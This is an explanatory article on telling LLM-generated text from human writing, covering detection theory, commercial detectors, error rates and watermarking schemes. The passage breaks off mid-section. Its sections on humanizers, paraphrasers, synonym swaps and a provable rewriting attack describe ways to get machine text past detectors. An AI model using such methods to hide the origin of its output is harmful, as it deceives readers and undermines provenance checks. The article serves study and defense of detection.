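# Telling LLM-generated text from human-written text: detection and watermarking

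## What it means for machine text to be indistinguishable from human text

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use LLMs to write text that often reads as if a person wrote it. Detection is the attempt to tell LLM-generated text from human-written text. Researchers were already building tools to detect GPT-2's output in 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made detection a problem for schools and publishers too.

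Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, listed "Indistinguishability between Generated and Human-Written Text" among sixteen open challenges. They give five reasons to want detection. Four concern misuse: false stories that cite fake studies, plagiarism, imitation of someone's writing style, and bulk phishing emails. The fifth is that developers may accidentally include inferior machine text in the data they use to train models.

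A post-hoc detector judges whether a machine wrote a text from the text alone, with no mark placed in advance. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that is created and later detected with a secret key. Both methods can fail under a paraphrasing attack, in which another model rewords the text to evade detection while keeping its meaning. One paraphraser cut the accuracy of DetectGPT, a post-hoc detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

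The difficulty of detecting machine text might come from poor tools or from a limit that no tool can pass. To tell which, we need an exact definition of "indistinguishable."

### How a model picks its words

An LLM writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. At each step, the LLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

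Entropy measures how uncertain a model's choice of each token is. In bits, it is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all the candidate tokens. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits. After "The capital of France is", one token might have 99% of the probability and another the remaining 1%, which gives about 0.08 bits. A person and a model will probably write the same thing there, so the evidence of which one wrote the text has to come from choices with higher entropy.

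Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability that the model writes the whole text. A model with a fixed prompt and settings therefore defines a probability distribution over texts, which may be close to or far from the distribution of human texts.

### Three questions about authorship

Someone who asks whether a text is "AI-generated" may want to know any of these:

- Did a model produce these words?
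- Did a model help?
- Which model was it?

Consider a student who writes an essay and has a model polish it. A model helped, certainly. Whether it produced the words depends on how many it replaced, and nobody has an agreed line for that. Another student writes an essay in Korean and has a model translate it. Here the model chose every English word, although the argument and the examples are the student's own. A teacher who wants to know who did the thinking would be misled by a detector that was always right about the words. (Which model it was matters less to the teacher than to a company that wants to recognise its own output.)

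Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the field has no consistent definition of LLM-generated text. One definition they collect includes any text a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which covers both an essay written by a model and a student's own essay polished by one. Another includes content "generated by LLMs", which leaves it unclear whether the polished essay counts.

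Geng and Poibeau also had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, then tested the results with a detector called Fast-DetectGPT. Turing's original scored 33% likely to be machine-written. The twenty reworked versions scored from 19% to 79%, and ten scored lower than the original. GPT-3.5's version scored 27% when the prompt asked it to polish the paragraph and 79% when the prompt also included "please". The test used only one paragraph, which is famous and which the detector's underlying model has probably seen, so the results are weak evidence about error rates in general. But they do show that a single score can be a poor measure of a model's involvement. Geng and Poibeau also list translation as a way to produce LLM text, but they did not test it.

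Some newer work treats model-assisted writing as a separate category. The two-way version of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, could not separate polished human text from generated text, so its developers trained a three-way version on about 114,000 human passages, 114,000 generated ones and 71,000 polished ones. The distinction matters in practice because some conferences let reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to generate one. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that such rules cannot currently be enforced.

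### Error rates and base rates

A detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. These rates alone don't determine the probability that a flagged text is machine-written, which also depends on how common machine-written text is among the texts checked.

In a set of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of machine-written text will correctly flag 90. With a 1% false positive rate, it will also flag 9 of the 900 human-written essays. With a 10% rate, it will flag 90 of them, so a flagged essay is as likely to be human-written as machine-written.

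Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct. If half are, 95% are correct. A score of "98% AI-generated" therefore does not mean a 98% chance that the student cheated, unless someone has calibrated the score for a population like that student's.

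Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine text above a random human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of the human texts, so a detector with a good AUROC can still catch few machine texts at a false positive rate a school could accept.

### The argument that detection must fail

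Total variation distance (TV) is the exact measure of how far apart two sources are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no text in common.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible replies. People give them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of replies. Here it is 0.1, the difference for the first reply alone. A detector that flags only the first reply catches 50% of the model's replies and wrongly flags 40% of the human ones. No other detector has a larger gap between these two rates.

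Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, built their case against detection on this measure. It goes as follows:

1. A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. However it works inside, the threshold picks out some set of texts.
2. The true positive rate is the probability that the model's output falls in that set, and the false positive rate is the same probability for human writing. The gap between them cannot exceed TV, so the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV.
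3. Plotting that ceiling for every false positive rate from 0 to 1 and taking the area beneath it gives AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.
4. Better models come closer to human writing, so TV shrinks and the ceiling falls with it.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

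This ceiling on detection is mathematically proven and applies to every possible detector. It is also stricter than it looks from the AUROC column. When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, a detector could reach an AUROC of 0.875 and still miss about half the machine text at a 1% false positive rate.

Sadasivan and colleagues explicitly assume that better models come closer to human writing, and they support this with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token sequences, and larger networks got closer to it. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five classes, compared the class sequences in its output with those in human web text, and found smaller distances for larger versions of GPT-2. The second result is weaker than it looks because merging tokens into classes can only hide differences,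 so the distance between the texts could be large even when the distance between the class sequences is small.

Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, treats convergence on human writing as the goal of LLM training. This describes the stage when a model learns to predict human text better than it describes the later stage, when developers tune a chatbot toward answers that people rate highly. Whether current models do write more like people has to be measured.

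One version of the argument does not require models to improve. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, starts from the fact that students write differently from one another, so a university has no single human distribution. Suppose 10% of students write within TV 0.05 of the model, and a detector catches 80% of machine text. By the same inequality, it must flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, or 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead limits the false positive rate to 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine text. Garland chose these inputs for illustration and nobody has measured them, so the example shows the form of the trade-off but not its size at a real university. In a related result, *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) shows that no test can reliably separate a machine's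 output from the text of a plausible human source once edits make the two follow the same distribution.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a technical objection to the bound. Computers draw tokens with pseudorandom numbers, so in practice a model can produce only the texts its random seeds lead to, and the true total variation distance between its output and human writing is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no detector could exploit this in reasonable time without knowing the seed. A detector that shares a secret with the model has an advantage, and watermarks rely on this.

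### The reply: small differences add up

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept this ceiling on detection but think the conclusion drawn from it is too pessimistic. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, a single text is nearly useless as evidence, but many texts from the same source can together be useful.

The four-reply example shows why. Among 100 replies from one account, the first of the four possible replies appears about 40 times if a human wrote them and 50 if the model did, give or take 5. A cut-off at 45 misidentifies the writer about 16% of the time. With 400 replies, the expected counts are 160 and 200, give or take 10, and a cut-off at 180 is wrong about 2% of the time.

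Unless human and machine text have exactly the same distribution, the total variation distance (TV) between batches of n independent texts from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed to tell the two apart scales as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text. That is on the order of a hundred texts at TV = 0.1 and ten thousand at TV = 0.01.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs with GPT-2 counterparts. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a second independent text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the pairing probably changed something else as well. The improvement agrees with the theory, but its size is a poor guide to how much extra texts help.

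The main dispute is whether the sentences in a document can be treated as independent samples. A 1,000-word essay has perhaps 50 sentences. Even if they were independent, each with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 between human and machine text, detection would require about a hundred. Sentences in a document also depend on one another, as Sadasivan and colleagues point out. They add that a teacher can hardly ask for several essays per assignment.

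Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent text. It groups sentences by topic, and the number of sentences needed for detection rises with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence within it. But an essay on one topic is a single group, so each new sentence raises the number needed as well as adding evidence. If the dependence is strong compared with TV, the essay may never have enough sentences, however long it gets.

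*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the debate, points to a partial remedy. Because the teacher knows the essay question, they can put it to several models and learn what machine-written essays on it look like, though this does not provide a second sample of the student's work.

The theorem applies much better to a social media account with thousands of posts. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a bot's owner may write some of the posts. If a human writes a random half of them, the total variation distance per post halves and detection needs four times as many posts, but a busy account can have that many.

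It is harder to decide which humans to compare the account with. Garland notes that both theorems assume the human distribution is known. Small differences from the human average add up over many posts, whether they come from a model or from one person's habits. If a second-language writer's habits are closer to the model's than to that average, more posts will make the detector more confident, wrongly, that a model wrote them.

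### Rewriting until the difference is gone

Chakraborty's theorem also assumes that the two distributions are fixed. In August 2026, Ponde, Das and colleagues asked in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* what happens if an attacker uses samples of human writing to change the machine's distribution.

Ponde and colleagues model a text as a fixed number of sentences in a fixed order, each with a finite list of acceptable phrasings. Every combination of phrasings must preserve the text's meaning and quality. The attacker repeatedly picks a sentence at random and redraws its phrasing, using a language model to score the whole text. A single number, β, sets how strongly the draw favours high-scoring versions. Ponde and colleagues prove that the distribution of the rewritten text converges exponentially fast to one that depends on β and not on the starting text. In the simplest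 case, where each sentence is scored separately and every redraw is accepted, a 20-sentence text gets within 0.01 of its target distribution in total variation distance after about 150 redraws.

The attack's target is human writing only under the proof's assumption that a single value of β, the same for every topic, reproduces the human distribution exactly. This means that people write just as the scoring model would at that setting. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that training the scorer on human text does not guarantee this. If the assumption holds, the attacker can estimate β from human samples on other topics. Getting ten times closer to human writing then takes only about 46 more redraws in the 20-sentence case, but the paper's guarantee requires a hundred times as many human samples. The number of texts the detector needs also grows a hundredfold.

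A second version of the result, proved without the shared β, requires the attacker to have human samples of the same content. The number in its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of possible versions of the text. A text of twenty sentences, each with five possible phrasings, has about 95 trillion versions.

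## Detectors that judge unmarked text

How well any detector can perform depends on how much a model's writing differs from people's, and the size of that difference can't be determined by theory alone. Post-hoc detectors measure it indirectly, since any detector that works has found a difference. Some score a text using the probabilities a language model assigns to it. Others are neural network classifiers trained on many labelled examples.

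### Scoring a text by its probabilities

A language model can assign a probability to a text that it did not write. The simplest detector flags any text with a high average probability per token, but this score also depends on the subject, and a person's routine business letter may get a high one. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered copies of itself instead:

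1. Compute log p(x), the log of the probability that the model gives to the text x.
2. Blank out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and have a second model fill the gaps. Do this about 100 times.
3. Compute the log probability of every rewrite and take the average.
4. Subtract: d(x) = log p(x) − average log p(rewrites).
5. Divide d(x) by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, and flag the text if the result is above a threshold.

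In this illustrative example, DetectGPT uses a threshold of 1 standard deviation to judge two passages. The first has a log probability of −220, and its rewrites average −238 with a standard deviation of 6. The drop of 18 is 3 standard deviations, so DetectGPT flags the passage. The second has a log probability of −310, and its rewrites average −312 with a standard deviation of 8. That drop is a quarter of a standard deviation, so DetectGPT does not flag the passage.

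The idea is that a model tends to pick phrasings near a local peak of its own probabilities, so almost any small change to the text lowers the probability the model assigns it. A person's phrasing need not be near such a peak, so a small change may raise or lower that probability. Mitchell and colleagues remark that a model that imitates people imperfectly in effect watermarks its own text.

DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. DetectGPT also averaged 0.83 on two models with 175 billion parameters, which Mitchell and colleagues took as a sign that the distance between human and machine text may not shrink as models grow. Their results are mixed on that point, since AUROC on Wikipedia paragraphs fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX.

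DetectGPT works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which a teacher usually doesn't have. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tried using other models' probabilities instead. A model with 125 million parameters detected ChatGPT's output with an AUROC of 0.81, while a related model about fifty times larger reached only 0.58. The larger model gave high scores to a narrower range of machine text.

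*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaces the hundred rewrites with a single pass of the model, comparing each token with the alternatives the model predicted at that point. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two models. It divides the improbability of the text under one model by the improbability of one model's predictions under the other. This corrects for tokens that would be likely only after an unusual prompt.

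### Classifiers trained on examples

OpenAI released a trained classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Later classifiers do far better, and their makers credit the training data more than the network design.

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, built its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human document in the training set, they had a model write a "mirror" of the same length on the same topic, so that the classifier could not use topic or length to tell human and generated text apart. For example, the mirror of a five-star restaurant review was another five-star review of the same restaurant.

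Adding more random examples soon stopped helping, because most were easy to classify. Accuracy never passed 98%, even with a million examples. So Emi and Spero ran the half-trained classifier over the pool of human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, generated mirrors of those, retrained, and repeated the cycle. On human documents they had set aside, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

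GPTZero, a rival company, first relied on perplexity (how improbable the words are under a model) and burstiness (how much this varies across the text). Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, describe the company's current detector as a neural network with a training database of about 28.5 million documents. The detector sorts texts into human, AI and mixed. This removes an ambiguity in two-way detectors, where a score of 50% could mean either that half the text is certainly machine-written or that the whole text has an even chance of being so. A second output scores each sentence. The AI class has subclasses for pure machine text, human text that a model has polished, and machine text that a model has reworded.

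### Why newer models are still recognisable

Sadasivan and colleagues' argument assumes that better models write more like people. Pangram's staff think that post-training, which tunes a model into a helpful assistant, makes its writing less like a person's. A reader's comment under Scott Aaronson's 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* quotes their explanation that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because they only approximated the range of human writing, while later models have acquired strong preferences. Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) compares detection to identifying an author, because a model remains a single author with constrained habits however capable it becomes.

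Total variation distance compares the whole distribution of a model's text with that of human text, and doesn't measure the quality of any one text. People write in many styles, so a model that writes excellent English in only one style can be far from the distribution of human writing. A model's writing could even get better as this distance grows.

Pangram sells a detector, and its explanation is partly a guess about its own product. Its chief executive, Max Spero, called the classifier a black box in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*. There is some outside support for the explanation, though. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a finding that text from base models, which have had no post-training, looks human to commercial detectors. It also cites a detector that divides a text's probability under a tuned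 model by its probability under the corresponding base model. That ratio isolates what post-training changed, and it separated human from machine text better than Binoculars did.

The difference may persist while its form changes, and this is bad for older detectors. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models rewrite news items and speeches from US federal agencies in stereotypical AI prose. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did worse than chance on the results, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human original as the more machine-like of the two. Yet a general-purpose model called Jev, simply asked who had produced each text, reached 0.94 on the full set of rewrites, which included some by older models. (It also called 24% of the human originals AI at its default threshold.)

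### Results on plain human and plain machine text

The best-known independent audit of these detectors is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Pangram wrongly flagged under 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of any model's texts in any genre. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of machine-written ones. An open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on genre.

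These rates are somewhat better than the detectors would achieve in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose, for each detector and genre, the threshold that worked best on the same texts they were testing. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a teacher could not know these values in advance.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested commercial detectors at their default settings on 495 passages from before 2022, five by each of 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Even if the passages were independent, zero errors in 495 would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The uncertainty is larger because passages by the same author are likely to be similar.

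When Epoch AI gave three current models a short, plain prompt, the detectors caught at least 99% of the output. When it gave the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% and GPTZero missed 11%. In scientific writing, both missed about a quarter. A model's default style is evidently strong, but examples can partly override it.

People can learn to recognise these habits too. Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cited research in which human judges did little better than chance. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave annotators 300 non-fiction articles, and the majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong on only one. eSchool News (2025) reported that Pangram did best among the automated detectors in the study. GPTZero objects on its *AI Detection* page that the study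 used a January 2025 version of its detector without saying so in the paper. Detectors change every few months, so the same objection applies to most comparisons in this field, including favourable ones. The five readers' accuracy is strong evidence that LLM-generated and human-written text really differ, but schools could not practically have such readers check every essay.

### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

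The results look much worse once a model edits human writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rework 642 academic paper abstracts, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older originals. After what the study calls light edits, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

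The word "light" understates the editing here. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human-like and change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Whether flagging such a text is an error depends on what the detector is supposed to find.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent originals, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians' ordinary style might trigger the detectors, since Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long and academic words. Undisclosed use of models is at least as good an explanation, though, because the older theology abstracts produced no flags.

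*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports a much lower detection rate for edited text. The study used reviews of conference papers from 2017 or earlier and versions generated with different amounts of model involvement, about 50,000 reviews in all. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%, though both may have trained on these public reviews. Of the human reviews that a model had polished, Pangram labelled 3.1% as AI and GPTZero labelled 3.4%.

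Differences in method help explain why one study found a rate of 3% and the other up to 80%. In the peer-review study, the researchers told the model to preserve structure, meaning and technical content, and they discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. They counted only the verdict "AI", not "Mixed", while Karr and colleagues counted every score of 0.5 or more. Even 3% is high for enforcing a misconduct rule. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and if reviewers had polished all of them with an LLM, a 3% rate would mean more than 2,250 false accusations.

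Detectors might wrongly flag longer documents less often, because they can judge them in several pieces. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, after Pangram flagged a large share of their text. If a detector's errors were independent, a polished paper would rarely have most of its pieces flagged by chance. The errors may not be independent, since one author's style runs through the whole paper, and the peer-review study provides no evidence either way.

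In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had small open models write texts from scratch and rewrite human ones. At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the texts written from scratch but 31% of the rewritten ones, while Binoculars caught 94% and 15%. Perrone and Romano treat the low figures as a failure to detect machine wording, whereas Karr and colleagues treat high figures on similar texts as a risk to honest writers. A detector that never flagged edited text would therefore fail Perrone and Romano's test but pass Karr and colleagues' test.

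*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) proposes that every test state the minimum share of machine-written tokens that makes a document count as AI. Many datasets don't state this share and label a document as AI if a model was involved at all, so their results aren't comparable with those of a test that allows polishing by a model.

Detection also depends on which model generated the text. Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars on texts from four recent commercial models and report that it caught between 0% and 42%, depending on the type of text, at the same 1% false positive rate. It caught 94% in Perrone and Romano's test, where the texts came from much smaller models, though the two teams also ran Binoculars on different underlying models. Adam and colleagues work for a competitor of the free tools, but Wang and colleagues' below-chance results support the same conclusion.

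### Writers working in a second language

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran several detectors on 91 human essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The false positive rate was above 60%, probably because learners use simpler and more predictable words, and detectors that look for high-probability text classify such writing as machine-generated.

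Current classifiers have mostly stopped making this error on unedited essays, according to their makers. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of Pangram's training data and report no false positives on them. They also report none on 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09%) on 5,600 essays by university students in Asia. They report that GPTZero's updated detector flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% if the verdict "possible AI content" does not count as a flag.

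The risk to these writers now comes more from having a model translate a draft or smooth their English, because the model then chooses the wording they submit. The peer-review study found similar false positive rates for translated and polished reviews, but edits like those from the grammar checker Grammarly did not cause the problem. Karr and colleagues raise the same worry but did not test multilingual writers.

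### Humanizers, paraphrasers and stored outputs

A humanizer is a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to get it past detectors. *DAMAGE* (2025), a study from Pangram, sorts such tools into three tiers by the fluency of their output. Tests of how well they work disagree wildly, even about the same two detectors:

| Test | Rewriting | Pangram still flags | GPTZero still flags |
|---|---|---|---|
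| Adam and colleagues | Nine humanizers and other paraphrasing methods | 49.7% | 93.5% |
| *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* | Paraphrasing aimed at detectors | 92.8% | 86.7% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2023–2025 | Undetectable AI, a humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

In a fourth result, from Jabarian and Imas, Pangram withstood a humanizer called StealthGPT, while GPTZero was vulnerable to it. GPTZero did better than Pangram in its own test, but it had an advantage there because it had trained on output from the same list of humanizers. Counting "Mixed" verdicts raises the peer-review figures. Karr and colleagues' set includes both fully generated abstracts and human abstracts that Gemini had reworked.

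The same brand of humanizer can do well in one test and poorly in another. In Karr and colleagues' study, Undetectable AI got over 96% of texts past both detectors. In the October 2026 data that Wang and colleagues took from a public leaderboard, seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's rewrites an average probability of 13% of being human. The averages for the other ten tools ranged from 18% to 96%. The versions, settings and source texts differed, so any claim about whether humanizers defeat detection applies only to the tool, detector and month tested.

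Rewriting can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting by 11 tools. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were sample phrases whose rewording did no harm, but ten of the tools still altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents. Karr and colleagues did not check whether their humanized abstracts kept their meaning, so some of the abstracts that evaded detection may have been unusable.

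DIPPER, the paraphraser that made DetectGPT almost useless, is a model that rewords whole paragraphs. Krishna and colleagues (2023) built it for *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. It has since lost much of its effect. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine openly available detectors on text that DIPPER had reworded once. All nine caught less than before, but the loss was often small. Binoculars, for example, fell from 74% to 68% at a 1% false positive rate. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced detection more, cutting Binoculars to 30%. The two trained classifiers lost less, although they had caught only about a quarter of the unaltered machine text.

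Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts, which most robustness tests leave unchanged. When they added invisible characters, which can enter a document through copying and formatting, one detector flagged 98% of human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Removing those characters before scoring fixed the problem.

Krishna and colleagues propose a defence called retrieval, which relies on meaning rather than style. The company that runs a model stores everything the model generates, then searches the store for a passage with nearly the same meaning as the suspect text. A paraphrase still matches because it keeps the meaning. In a test with 15 million stored texts, this method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs while flagging 1% of human text.

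The method finds only text that the company generated, so it cannot detect text from a model that someone runs on their own computer. It also requires the company to keep its users' conversations. Another commenter on Aaronson's post suggested storing only digests, short codes computed from pieces of each text, so that nobody could read the originals. But a digest changes whenever the wording does, so a store of digests would miss the paraphrases that retrieval is meant to catch.

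## How watermarks are written into text, read and removed

Unlike retrieval, a watermark doesn't require a company to store what its model writes, only a secret key.

### A list of favoured words at every step

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list scheme. The software that runs the model does the following for each token:

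1. Combine the secret key with the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. Add a bonus δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then convert the scores to probabilities as usual.
4. Draw the next token from those probabilities.

A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If green tokens had half the probability before the bonus, they have 88% after it. If one red token had 99% and green tokens shared the other 1%, the red token still has 93%. So the model will nearly always write "Obama" after "Barack", even when "Obama" is red. A stricter version in the same paper bans red tokens and would block "Obama" about half the time.

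To read the watermark, the detector rebuilds each list from the key and the preceding token and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. In a text of T tokens, someone who doesn't know the lists should produce about γT green ones, and the detector measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text has an expected count of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed z = 4.

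That false positive rate comes from the random lists and not from a sample of human writing. It should therefore be the same for a second-language student as for a novelist, which no post-hoc detector can promise. (Repeated phrases would upset the calculation, so detectors usually score each repeat only once.)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 on passages of about 200 tokens that a small model wrote to continue news articles. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them exceeded the detection threshold of z = 4.

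### Keeping the model's probabilities

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, but a distortion-free watermark leaves them unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first distortion-free watermark in 2022, while he was a guest researcher at OpenAI. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chooses each token. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to give every candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

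Suppose two tokens have p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, and the key assigns them r = 0.5 and r = 0.8. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315 and 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.572, so the second token wins. The rule is equivalent to a race in which each token's finishing time is −ln(r)/p, which gives times of 1.16 and 0.56 here. Over random keys, the first token has exactly a 60% chance of winning and the second has a 40% chance, matching the model's probabilities.

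The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1−r). In unmarked text, r averages 0.5 and each token adds 1 to the sum on average. The tokens chosen by the watermark tend to have a higher r, with an average of 1/(1+p), where p is the probability the model gave the token. For p = 0.4, that average is 0.71.

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. The watermarking key gives each token a 0 or a 1 for each round. In each round, candidates are compared in pairs and the one with the higher value advances. A random draw breaks ties.

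Suppose the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "grey". In round one, the key gives "grey" a 0 and "overcast" and "windy" a 1, so both go through. In round two, it gives "overcast" a 0 and "windy" a 1, so the model writes "windy". The detector averages these values over the whole text. The average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

A single round shows why the token probabilities stay the same. A token with probability p fills both places with probability p² and exactly one place with probability 2p(1−p). It always wins in the first case and, with a random key, wins half the time in the second. Its total chance of winning is therefore p² + p(1−p) = p.

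### Does a watermark make the prose worse?

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) makes its objection in the title. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* objects more precisely that the model will sometimes "select a less precise word" because the watermark favours it.

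Even without a watermark, a language model draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, rather than always picking the most probable one. If "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, the model writes "grey" four times in ten. A distortion-free scheme produces "grey" at the same rate over many keys, and it can't produce a word to which the model gave zero probability.

The best evidence on whether watermarking affects text quality comes from a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of its traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also reports no effect in its own tests but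 gives no figures.

Distortion-free schemes can still have a fault that people rating one answer at a time would miss, because it appears only across answers. Their guarantee holds only on average over keys, while a company may use one key for a long time. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so the same prompt returns the same answer every time. That is a problem for someone who asks for five different slogans, or for a program that generates many solutions and keeps the best.

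OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, limits this loss with an "entropy budget", β, the share of each token's entropy that the key may remove on average. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain technical report, gave a simplified example to a Chinese science newspaper, in 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"*. In it, a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and both words remain possible under any single key. Under each key, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88, so the watermark removes about 12% of it.

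The full scheme first sorts the vocabulary into random blocks. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) goes through the technical report's example, where the text so far is "The morning was":

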